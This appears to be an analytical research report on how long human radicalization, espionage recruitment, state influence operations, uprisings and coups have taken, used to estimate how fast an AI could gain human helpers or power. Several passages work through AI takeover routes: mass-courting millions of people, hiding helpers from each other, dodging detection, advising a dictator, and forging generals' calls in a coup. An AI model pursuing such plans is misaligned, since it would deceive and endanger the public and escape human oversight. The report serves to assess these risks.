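START, a terrorism research centre led by the University of Maryland, keeps PIRUS, a database of 1,867 extremists of all kinds who radicalized in the United States. START's *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018) reports how long Americans who wanted to fight abroad took from first exposure to extremist beliefs to first attempt to travel. According to START, far-right extremists in the database typically radicalized more slowly than Islamist or far-left ones.

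| Source | Group | Time to action |
|---|---|---|
| Klausen | All offenders with a known starting date | Median 50 months |
| Klausen | Started before 2010 | Median 64 months |
| Klausen | Started in 2010 or later | Median 18.5 months |
| START | Would-be foreign fighters, 2005 | Average about 18 months |
| START | Would-be foreign fighters, 2016 | Average 13 months |
| Jayasumana and Klausen | American and British jihadists | Median 24 months |
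| Jayasumana and Klausen | 21 violent "incels", from an online movement of misogynist men | Median 36 months |

Klausen attributes the fall from 64 months to 18.5 partly to social media and partly to Islamic State, which took almost anyone. But her data end around 2015, so someone who became interested in 2013 and needed 64 months couldn't appear in them. She could have found a median very close to 18.5 months even if nothing had changed. If people kept starting at a steady rate from 2010 to the end of 2015, half of them still needed more than 64 months, and each person's chance of acting was the same every month, then those who had acted by the end of 2015 would show a median of between 17 and 18 months.

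That calculation is crude, since real recruits rarely act in their first weeks. Still, much of the apparent acceleration could come from slow cases that hadn't finished yet. START's five-month fall is smaller, but it is based on 116 people over twelve years, and the average fluctuates from year to year.

Police also cut some cases short. Of the 26 people in Klausen's later group who first radicalized online, ten went to jail after contacting an undercover agent, so it is unknown how long they would have taken otherwise.

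### When the clock starts

Officials often describe much shorter times. An FBI official told Klausen that the opportunity to intervene was "a matter of days, not weeks." In August 2024 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, said that more Australians were being radicalized, and more quickly. Security services in other countries have described minors who radicalized within weeks.

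Both kinds of estimate can be right if they start at different points. People in Klausen's later group typically took only about six months to go from the first visible change in behaviour to planning a crime. A teacher or police officer who notices a teenager late sees the last few weeks of a longer process. One of Britain's youngest convicted terrorists, a neo-Nazi, was 16 when he was convicted but had started gathering terrorist material at 13.

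Recruits' own accounts of how long they took to radicalize are unreliable. Douglas McCain, an American who died fighting for Islamic State in 2014, tweeted that year that he had converted to Islam ten years earlier. Klausen thinks McCain backdated his conversion to fit his new beliefs, and estimates that his radicalization took about four years.

Only four of her offenders took six months or less, and a close friend, relative or partner had drawn in each of them. The internet wasn't the main influence for any of them. An AI that somebody regards as a close friend might have the same effect, but that is speculation.

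### Who never joins, and who joins but has no access

These files cover only people who eventually acted or were caught trying, and leave out those who watched the same videos and lost interest. The median of two years therefore measures how long successful recruitment took, but doesn't show how many people a recruiter would have to approach.

The sociologist Eileen Barker could also count the people who didn't join, because she studied them from the moment they walked in. *The Making of a Moonie*, her 1984 book on the Unification Church, covers about a thousand people who attended one of the church's residential workshops around London in 1979. About 90 percent had no further involvement. Around 8 percent joined for more than a week, but less than 4 percent were still members two years later. Those who joined did so within weeks, far faster than the jihadists. All the guests had already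 agreed to spend a weekend with the church, so the recruitment rate among strangers approached in the street must have been much lower.

Spy agencies face another delay, because a recruit is of little use without access to secrets. The Soviet agent Arnold Deutsch recruited Kim Philby in London in 1934, but Philby didn't join British intelligence until 1940. Gabriele Gast, a West German student, fell in love with an East German agent in 1968 and started work at West Germany's foreign intelligence service five years later. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames already had access when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in April 1985, and by June he had handed over the names of some of the CIA's most important Soviet sources.

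A recruiter can therefore win someone over in weeks, but getting that person into the right job takes years. Finding a willing person who is already in the job avoids that delay, but there are far fewer people to choose from.

### A week of friendship with an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent made contact with targets and built trust. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

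The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust. Twenty-two people each texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day per partner over seven days, believing that both were human. One partner was human, and the other was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays to its messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of participants (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18 percent (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. When the AI forgot someone's name, it apologized for being forgetful and the conversation continued.

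The comparison has several weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so people may have preferred one app to the other. A gap of six people could also be partly due to chance. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced fraudsters would probably have done better. And because the study required daily chats, it doesn't show how many people would have stopped replying to a stranger.

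Within one week, an AI got nearly half the people who kept talking to it to do a small favour that cost them nothing. Gressel and colleagues warn that the result doesn't predict how many would have handed over money, and it is an even weaker guide to how many would have broken the law.

### Attachment, belief and action

Some people form much stronger bonds with chatbots without anyone planning it. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over 21 days and roughly 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could threaten internet security. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and he wrote to warn government agencies. He stopped believing this after a rival company's chatbot told him it was almost certainly false.

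Such cases involve a small share of users but many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. These problems are hard to detect, and OpenAI's estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused them or how long they took to develop.

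Users can become attached to a chatbot without forming strange beliefs, or form strange beliefs without acting on them. Even those who act don't necessarily act for the AI. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, attached users protested until the company brought it back for paying customers. They wanted their companion back, so the protest served their own interests as well as the model's survival. Brooks wrote his letters because he believed in his own discovery. Both cases fall far short of a user risking prison because a chatbot asked.

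The offenders in Klausen's files usually joined a circle of extremist friends before they first talked about acting, and the reverse order appeared in only 9 percent of cases. If friends matter that much, a single chatbot may not be enough to recruit someone. An AI could invent a group of online friends, but the peers who encouraged these offenders were mostly cousins, siblings and schoolmates they met in person.

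### Courting ten million people at once

The strongest reason to think an AI could recruit people quickly is that it can court a huge number at once and keep only those who respond. Fraud gangs already do this. They message strangers in bulk, learn about their jobs, families and investments in the first few conversations, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to answer. Gressel and colleagues found that the gangs routinely use AI tools, but insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation.

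Suppose one person in a thousand would ever agree to help an AI with something seriously wrong, and 3 percent of those would commit within six months. The first figure is invented, and the second comes from Klausen's 135 offenders, four of whom were that fast. An AI that approached 10 million people would then find 10,000 eventual helpers, 300 of them ready within six months. It wouldn't matter that the median recruit took years, because the AI could work with the fastest ones.

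This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why the medians above are a bad guide to how soon an AI could have its first helpers. But approaching 10 million people would also make the AI likely to be caught. If only one person in a million recognized the approach and got somebody to investigate, the AI should expect ten investigations. To keep a 90 percent chance of having none, it would have to stop after about 105,000 people, which would give it three helpers in six months instead of 300.

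How serious this is depends on what the approach looks like. A friendly chat gives people little to report. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three companies' content filters. The filters identified none of them as scams, and every alarm they raised was over an innocent remark. An AI could screen people through friendly chat for months and reveal itself only when it asked for something improper.

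But conversations leave records that investigators can search. In START's data, 39 percent of would-be foreign fighters who used social media reached a war zone, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. Among people plotting attacks in the United States, two of the 20 who used social media to organize their plot (10 percent) carried it out, compared with 36 percent of those who stayed off social media. The numbers are small, but talking to more people online doesn't seem to have made plots more likely to succeed.

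Helpers can also change their minds. Colleen LaRose, an American who joined a plot to kill a Swedish artist, later called the FBI for help getting home. If each helper has a 2 percent chance of confessing in any month, one helper has a 78 percent chance of staying silent for a year, but there is only a 9 percent chance that ten helpers all will. An AI could limit the damage by never telling helpers about each other or the purpose of their tasks. It would then have to do all the coordination itself, and a helper who doesn't know the plan can't fix it when something goes wrong.

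Approaching many people helps least when the plan needs someone in a particular job. If 2,000 people in the world can give access to the necessary network, the same success rates yield an average of 0.06 helpers in six months, or about a 6 percent chance of getting one. The many-targets argument is strong for tasks that almost anyone can do, such as renting a server or receiving a parcel.

### Persuading one ruler

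An AI might need to recruit only a country's leader if power there is concentrated and officials obey orders from above, because the leader could then direct everyone else. The AI could offer a dictator better weapons or early warning of plots in return for data centres and protection from regulation. Autocracies may be especially vulnerable to this because fewer institutions can stop a ruler who makes a bad bargain.

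But an AI that needs to recruit a particular president can't give up on him and try thousands of other people, and a failed attempt could alert the security service that protects him. Even if it succeeded, ministers and generals might refuse to carry out his orders, or remove him.

The timelines for recruiting extremists and spies may still overstate how long an AI in this position would need. Those recruits had to accept that they were breaking the law or betraying their country, and most people take a long time to reach that point, if they ever do. A president who follows his AI adviser's recommendations doesn't have to betray anyone, because each decision can be lawful and sensible, and he may never notice that he has committed himself to anything.

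## Records of state influence operations

An AI that does not advise a president might instead try to persuade voters under false names. Governments have used false names to influence voters in other countries for decades. Unlike the paid volunteers in persuasion trials, those voters had not agreed to listen and could ignore the messages.

### How long campaigns last

*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) catalogues 76 campaigns in which a state tried to influence another country's politics, and 20 in which a government targeted its own citizens. It counts only campaigns whose content appeared to come from ordinary locals, which excludes open propaganda. The foreign campaigns lasted 2.7 years on average, with a median of two. The domestic ones lasted 4.5 years on average, with a median of four.

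The researchers used news stories and research reports to measure each campaign from its earliest known activity to its latest. The figures therefore mostly omit months spent hiring writers before the first post, and they omit anything after 2019, when the dataset ends. Seventeen of the 20 domestic campaigns and 24 of the 76 foreign ones were active in that final year, so many of the true durations may be longer.

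The average of 2.7 years for foreign campaigns may also be too high, because the researchers probably counted both the first and the last calendar year. A campaign that ran from December 2016 to January 2017 would then count as two years. The same report gives the number of campaigns that started and ended in each year, and the average gap between start and end is only about 1.7 years. Counting both years would explain only part of the difference for domestic campaigns, where the gap is 3.0 years and the reported average is 4.5. "One to three years" is a safer summary of a typical foreign campaign than 2.7.

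A campaign in this dataset is one attacker pursuing one political goal in one target country, so an organization can keep working long after any single campaign ends. Each case needed at least three published sources, so the data leave out any campaign that nobody noticed, however successful it was.

### Four operations

The Soviet rumour that the United States had created AIDS took years to catch on. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a Soviet-funded Indian newspaper, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the virus came from an American military laboratory. *Patriot* had a circulation of only 35,000, and according to the history website Bunk the letter didn't cause the panic Soviet agents had hoped for. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* puts the campaign's probable start in 1983, but the earliest conclusive evidence is a KGB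 message from September 1985.

The following month the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story and cited the *Patriot* letter in support, as East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) describes. Less than 18 months later, the American official Bailey wrote in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) that the story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries. Russia officially retracted the claim only in 1992, according to Out's *Soviet Union Pushed 1980s Conspiracy* (2017). Nobody can say how many people believed it because of the KGB, since AIDS was already bitterly controversial in the United States.

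The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg linked to the Russian government, registered in 2013 and had a department for American social media by about April 2014. In June 2015 *The New York Times Magazine* connected it to an online hoax about a chemical disaster in Louisiana. But Facebook didn't disclose the agency's political advertisements until September 2017, ten months after the presidential election they were meant to influence. Facebook later estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts. *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly* (Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt, 2020) notes that the agency was still trying to recruit writers in September 2020.

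Secondary Infektion was another Russian operation, and its operators hid far better. (The name echoes "Operation Infektion", a popular label for the AIDS campaign, which East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, called "Denver", according to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*.) *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) traced it from January 2014 to early 2020. Facebook found the first accounts in May 2019, more than five years after the operation began. By then the operators had spread forged letters and false stories across hundreds of websites, usually creating an account, posting once and abandoning it within an hour.

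This made the operation hard to trace, but it also meant that every new account started with no followers. Almost none of the 2,500 items that Nimmo and colleagues found got any measurable response, apart from the occasional reader calling the poster a Russian troll. The one clear exception came in late 2019, after the operation was first exposed, when it leaked apparently genuine documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States. The leak became news just before a British general election. The Labour Party, which used the documents in its campaign, lost the election.

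The operators could change subjects quickly. They published their first attack on Turkey a week after it shot down a Russian jet on 24 November 2015.

In the Doppelganger operation, which began around May 2022, Russian contractors copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and filled the copies with invented articles, many of them against support for Ukraine. The research group EU DisinfoLab and Facebook's owner, Meta, exposed the operation that September. The operation continued, and the American government was still seizing its web addresses two years later.

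| Operation | Set-up | Active | Time to exposure | Reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS rumour | Unknown; 27 months from first letter to main launch | 1983 to late 1980s | At most 18 months after main launch | Newspapers in over 50 countries | Wide repetition; effect on belief unclear |
| Internet Research Agency, US campaign | Under a year | 2014 to at least 2018 | 14 months (press); over 3 years (Facebook) | Possibly 126 million people on Facebook | No measurable link with votes or attitudes on Twitter |
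| Secondary Infektion | Unknown | 2014 to 2020 | Over 5 years | 300 platforms, few readers | One leak became national news |
| Doppelganger | Unknown | 2022 to at least 2024 | About 4 months | Dozens of copied news sites | None clearly shown |

The operation that stayed hidden longest had almost no audience. An AI might be able to stay hidden while reaching more people if it could make thousands of accounts behave like unrelated people, but a larger audience is also more likely to include someone who becomes suspicious.

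### Did the Russian tweets change anyone's mind?

The best evidence on the Internet Research Agency's effect covers Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked Americans' survey answers from April 2016, October 2016 and just after the election to their Twitter accounts, with their permission. It tested whether people who followed accounts that spread the agency's posts changed their views more than others, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

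One reason may be who saw the posts. In Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election*, 1 percent of users account for 70 percent of exposures. Self-described strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. Most of them were already going to vote for Donald Trump, so much of the agency's effort went to people it had no need to persuade.

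The study was not an experiment, and it can't rule out a small effect or an effect on Facebook. Still, this is a poor result for an operation that had been running for more than two years. It also shows why the number of possible viewers, 126 million, is a nearly useless measure of power.

### Elites, headlines and distrust

A common reply is that voters' opinions are the wrong thing to measure. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) accept the Twitter result but point out that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. Eady and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that the campaign had no other consequences.

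Comparing heavily exposed people with lightly exposed people reveals only effects that differ between them. If a leak leads the evening news, both groups hear about it and may change their minds by the same amount, so the comparison would not detect the change. Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails in 2016 and released them through websites and newspapers, so a study of Twitter accounts would miss most of their effect. The British trade leak also needed only a few journalists and politicians to pick it up. An operation aimed at relations between governments might need even fewer people, perhaps one minister who believes a forged letter.

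But the same reply could be used to explain away any operation's failure. Americans' trust in their institutions was falling long before 2014, so low trust today is weak evidence that the agency caused it. The people running these campaigns also have an interest in claiming success. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied documents leaked from one of the Doppelganger contractors, concluded that anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost.

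Jacob Shapiro, one of the dataset's creators, expects most online efforts to have little effect, with some notable successes, and his view is probably closest to the truth. He gave it in Princeton SPIA's *Just How Influential Are Foreign Governments’ Social Influence Campaigns?* (2024). By then his team had counted 107 foreign attempts since 2011.

### Campaigns that were not trying to take power

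Hardly any of these operations aimed to control the target country. Martin and colleagues recorded goals such as helping a candidate, discrediting a critic, and setting two allies against each other. A sponsor in Moscow or Tehran could be content with weakening an opponent slightly, and had no plan to govern it.

A few campaigns in Africa came closer. In the Central African Republic, Russia used social media to exaggerate support for a president who already had close ties to people around the Kremlin. Before Madagascar's 2018 presidential election, Russia combined online manipulation with bribery and moved its support to new candidates as they became the frontrunner. Switching support to the frontrunner doesn't require changing many minds. An AI could do the same by offering help to whoever looks likely to win and asking for something in return after the election.

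The governments running the domestic campaigns already controlled the police and the courts. Their propaganda helped them keep power, which makes it closer to consolidation than to a seizure. These campaigns ran longer than the foreign ones, perhaps because a ruling party has to suppress its opponents every year, while a foreign campaign often loses its purpose after an election.

So the median of two years is about how long states typically kept a campaign going, not how long they needed to achieve something, let alone take over a country. Secondary Infektion could have gone on for another six years without getting any closer to power. But an AI that millions of people already consult might need much less time than any of these operations, because it wouldn't have to start with anonymous accounts and no followers. The records are therefore a weak guide in both directions, and are better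 evidence of how long covert persuasion can stay hidden than of how quickly it works.

### What AI speeds up

Schroeder and colleagues describe a "malicious AI swarm" as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that work towards a shared goal across several platforms with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of invented people, each with a different style, and adjust what they say as real users respond.

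Using AI agents would shorten set-up and cut costs. The Internet Research Agency gave its workers subjects to write about every day and ranked them partly by how well they wrote English. AI agents can write good English from the start and work day and night. Some delays would remain, because a new account looks suspicious if it claims years of interest in local politics. But an AI can age many accounts at once, so getting 1,000 accounts to six months old takes only six months.

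It is much less certain that AI also shortens the time an operation takes to have an effect. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour to find the most effective messages, but this would require an enormous audience. For example, if 2 percent of viewers share a post and a better version would raise this to 2.2 percent, the AI would have to show each version to about 80,000 people to detect the difference fairly reliably. Running 1,000 such tests in an hour would take about 160 million views. Effects on votes are harder to measure than shares, because the AI would have to wait until the election to find out which messages still influenced people.

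Another proposed tactic is for propagandists to publish masses of articles for web crawlers to collect, in the hope that AI companies will train chatbots on them. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" is already doing this. The tactic works with a delay, because the false stories enter a model only when its developer next trains one.

Schroeder and colleagues say the routes to political harm they describe are conditional. Much of the harm they fear would come slowly, as AI agents settled into communities and shifted how people there talk and what they regard as normal. That fits a gradual loss of control better than a takeover within weeks.

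Real cases so far mostly show AI saving operators labour. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its Claude models to run more than 100 political personas and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of the content went viral. A company that sells AI can see what a customer asked for, but it usually can't see whether readers changed their minds. Operators who run their own copies of open models won't appear in these companies' reports.

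The fastest effects may come from driving particular people out of public life, which doesn't require changing public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI personas could flood a politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse that looks spontaneous, and that the target may withdraw before anyone traces its source. An AI might do the same to election officials. If a disputed result depends on three officials and one resigns within days, the AI has gained something that a campaign aimed at millions of voters might not achieve in years.

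## How long uprisings, coups and elected takeovers have taken

Anonymous accounts have rarely changed how foreigners vote, but a government can fall without many people changing their minds. On 24 November 1989, a congress of Romania's Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as leader. On 22 December, he fled the capital by helicopter. Few Romanians can have come to dislike him in those four weeks. Most had disliked him for years, and many more of them began to show it.

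### Why one person can stop a riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows this way until all 100 are rioting.

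If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, and the other 99 people stay the same, the first rioter still breaks the window. But nobody else will join a riot of one, so the riot stops there.

Granovetter turned this into an equation, r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The riot stops growing once F(r) = r.

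Suppose the 100 thresholds instead follow a bell curve with an average of 25, as in another of his examples. If their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) is 12, the equation gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, everybody joins. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has slightly more people who will riot when few others have. Its riot takes eight rounds to reach about 15 people and only three more to reach 93. If each round were a weekly demonstration, an observer could decide after two months that the movement would stay small, and nearly everyone could have joined three weeks later.

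Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gave everyone some chance of joining too early or too late. At one of the noise levels it used, the riot that had stopped at one person would probably continue, because each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining in the next round. A gap in the chain then matters much less, and the outcome is easier to predict from how people feel on average. Random behaviour could also start a riot in a crowd with too few instigators. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

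### Governments that everyone pretends to support

*Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), uses a similar idea to explain revolutions. It assumes that people decide what to say in public by weighing the rewards or punishments that follow against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. While the opposition looks weak, many people who dislike the government praise it anyway. Kuran calls this preference falsification, and it keeps the opposition looking weak. If the opposition seems to grow, the result is a preference cascade, in which the boldest critics speak first and each one makes it a little safer for the next.

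In three of Kuran's examples, everybody publicly supports the government, so the countries would look equally calm to a visitor. In the first, if people came to believe that more than 20 percent of the country opposed the government, public opposition would spread until everybody joined it. In the second, they would have to believe that the figure was above 50 percent. In the third, no rumour about the opposition's strength could start a revolution, because too few people privately want one.

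Private opinion usually moves by a point or two a year. Slow changes in opinion, or in how harshly the government punishes its critics, can make an uprising much easier to set off without producing a single extra protester. Once an uprising starts, people join as quickly as they notice what others are doing.

Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study called his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told his associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the uprising. That December, his staff were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

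Kuran (1991) extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. He cites a survey from early 1990 in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. In 1989, only 23 percent of West Germans expected the two states to unite in the foreseeable future (German History in Documents and Images, *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*). Kowalczuk, Segert and colleagues (2019) write in *Das letzte Jahr der DDR* that most East Germans entered 1989 without hope.

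The theory is hard to refute, though. If a dictatorship lasts, its people may support it, or they may be hiding their views from each other. Other explanations could also account for the surprise. Few people expected Moscow to stop using its army to protect its allies in 1989, and protest became much safer when it did.

### Leipzig on Mondays

Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* recounts that a small congregation had met every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered there, some carrying banners calling for an open country. By 6 November, according to Lohmann, the crowd had grown to more than 300,000. On average, it had doubled about every eight days.

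*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) examines 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. The first cycle lasted 13 weeks, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. In Kuran's account, people already know that they want change and wait until it is safe to say so. Lohmann adds that they learn how bad the government is from the size of the crowd. A person who thinks she is one of a few unlucky people may see 70,000 others protesting and conclude that the government is the problem.

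In her theory, the effect of a protest depends on how turnout compares with what people expected. A crowd of 10,000 encourages people if they expected 1,000 and discourages them if they expected 50,000. The effect also depends on who comes, because observers learn little from known dissidents, who would protest against almost anything, and much more from a dentist who has never protested before.

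The most dangerous evening was 9 October, when the authorities had gathered thousands of police and soldiers in the city. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* describes a gathering that no group had organized and that the government did not try to crush. Anyone considering coming the next Monday then knew that the risk had fallen. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

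### An experiment with a 25 percent minority

Cascades depend on people who act regardless of what others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many such people it takes to start one, using 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed both partners a picture of the same face and asked them to name it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who kept using a different one.

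In the five groups where accomplices made up less than 25 percent of members, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the groups where accomplices made up 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others were using it. One failed group had just one fewer accomplice than its successful counterpart. Centola told Scientific American for *The 25% Revolution* that almost nothing seems to happen just below the threshold, so campaigners often give up without knowing how close they are.

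This experiment is weak evidence about politics. The participants wanted only to match their partners, so they had no reason to resist once enough partners had switched. They had no attachment to the made-up names they gave a stranger's face, and they did not risk prison for typing the wrong one. Centola and colleagues say the 25 percent threshold is not universal. In their model, it also rises with the number of past encounters people remember, and the participants behaved as if they remembered about 9 to 13. People may remember for decades what the police did to the last demonstrators, so the threshold in politics could be higher.

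The result applies more directly to online communities. In a forum with 30,000 real members, an AI would need to add 10,000 fake members to make up a quarter of the total. That might be enough to change which words people use or which jokes they find acceptable, but it would be much less likely to make them risk their jobs.

### Fast collapses and fast defeats

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and opposition parties had boycotted or disputed several elections. In June 2024 a court restored a rule reserving 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war. Students began mass protests on 1 July. Security forces and ruling-party supporters killed hundreds of people. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 percent, but by early August the protesters were demanding Hasina's resignation. She fled to India on 5 August, after the army declined to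 keep enforcing a curfew.

Nepal's government fell even faster. For years the same few politicians had taken turns as prime minister while young people left the country to find work. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Protests began in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the prime minister resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament.

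In both countries the government gave in on the original complaint and fell anyway. Kuran saw the same pattern in Iran, where the Shah jailed some of his own former ministers to please the opposition. A ruler losing support this quickly can't change course fast enough, and people don't believe him if he tries.

Romania's week-long uprising began in Timișoara, where people tried to stop the eviction of a pastor. Troops shot at demonstrators there on 17 December 1989. On 21 December, a crowd Ceaușescu had summoned in Bucharest to cheer him began to boo, and the army changed sides the next day. According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, middle-ranking party officials, retired generals and secret police officers had been plotting against him for some time and used the revolt to take over.

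If fast revolutions were the only evidence, it would be easy to conclude that rapid protests win. Failed uprisings can be just as fast.

| Uprising | First mass protests to outcome | Outcome | Soldiers and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, February 1917 | 4 days | Monarchy fell | Garrison joined the crowds |
| East Germany, 1953 | 2 days | Defeated | Soviet tanks intervened |
| Hungary, 1956 | 12 days | Defeated | Soviet army invaded |
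| Iran, 1977–79 | Over a year | Monarchy fell | Army finally declared itself neutral |
| China, 1989 | 7 weeks | Defeated | Army fired on crowds |
| East Germany, 1989 | 9 weeks | Wall opened | Held back |
| Romania, 1989 | 1 week | Ceaușescu fell | Fired, then changed sides |
| Belarus, 2020 | Several months | Defeated | Stayed loyal |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 5 weeks | Prime minister fled | Army stopped enforcing curfew |
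| Nepal, 2025 | 2 days | Prime minister resigned | Police fired, then lost control |
| Iran, 2025–26 | About 3 weeks | Defeated | Killed thousands |

Whether the security forces kept shooting predicts who won these uprisings much better than speed, which is a weak predictor. The two East German cases show this most clearly, since Soviet troops were in the country both times but left their barracks only in 1953. Kuran's model weights people by their influence, so a soldier in the capital counts far more than a farmer in a remote village. Khomeini told his followers not to attack soldiers, even if the soldiers shot at them, because he needed to win the soldiers over.

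The last row also shows the risk of generalizing from a single country. Iranian merchants began protesting over the collapse of the currency on 28 December 2025, and demonstrations spread across the country within days. In January 2026 the government shut down the internet and its forces killed thousands of people, a level of force the Shah had hesitated to use. By the end of the month the protests had mostly stopped, and the government was still in power.

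### How long whole campaigns last

These times begin with the first big crowds and leave out earlier organizing. In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average and succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with about nine years and 26 percent for violent ones.

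These averages include failed campaigns, so they are a better guide than Nepal for someone planning an uprising. But the dataset leaves out campaigns that never attracted 1,000 people. Success has also become rarer. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns begun since 2010 had succeeded, partly because governments had learned to counter them.

Chenoweth also noticed that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. This figure is consistent with the 25 percent in the naming experiment, because a country where one person in thirty will risk arrest probably has many more who agree but stay home. An AI that paid 3.5 percent of a population to march would be unlikely to get the same result, since paid marchers need not reflect such wider support.

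### Coups

A coup needs far fewer people and usually ends within days. Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* attributes this speed to soldiers' expectations of each other. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues or ending up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they think the others will join. Plotters try to capture the broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

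The same expectations can end a coup quickly. On the evening of 23 February 1981, armed officers seized Spain's parliament. After one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. The plotters had surrendered by noon the next day. The Soviet coup of August 1991 lasted three days. Its leaders controlled television but looked nervous at their press conference, while Boris Yeltsin denounced them from the top of a tank. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed the president. He went on air that evening and said he had the situation under control.

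The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half (227) succeeded. They treat a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, which suggests that the outcome is usually clear within about a week.

Singh also finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones, because everyone expects a general's orders to be obeyed. An AI might be well suited to this contest over expectations. If it could forge calls from several generals at once, it could convince a regional commander that everyone else had joined. The lie would need to last only a few hours. But the real generals could appear in public during those hours, and an AI has no troops of its own to send against them.

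### Elected leaders who take years

Elected leaders who want to escape checks on their power usually work much more slowly. They replace judges as posts fall vacant, change the election rules before the next vote and buy or intimidate newspapers. Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in May 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament and had a new constitution within a year. But V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate political systems, first reported in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's allies removed the judges of the constitutional court 23 months after he took office. They waited until the first day of a new parliament because they lacked the votes in the old one.

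These takeovers can also fail. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts and then lost the 2023 election. *How Democracies Prevail* (Vanessa Boese and colleagues at V-Dem, 2021) counted 59 periods of serious democratic decline since 1993, and democracy broke down in 36 of them.

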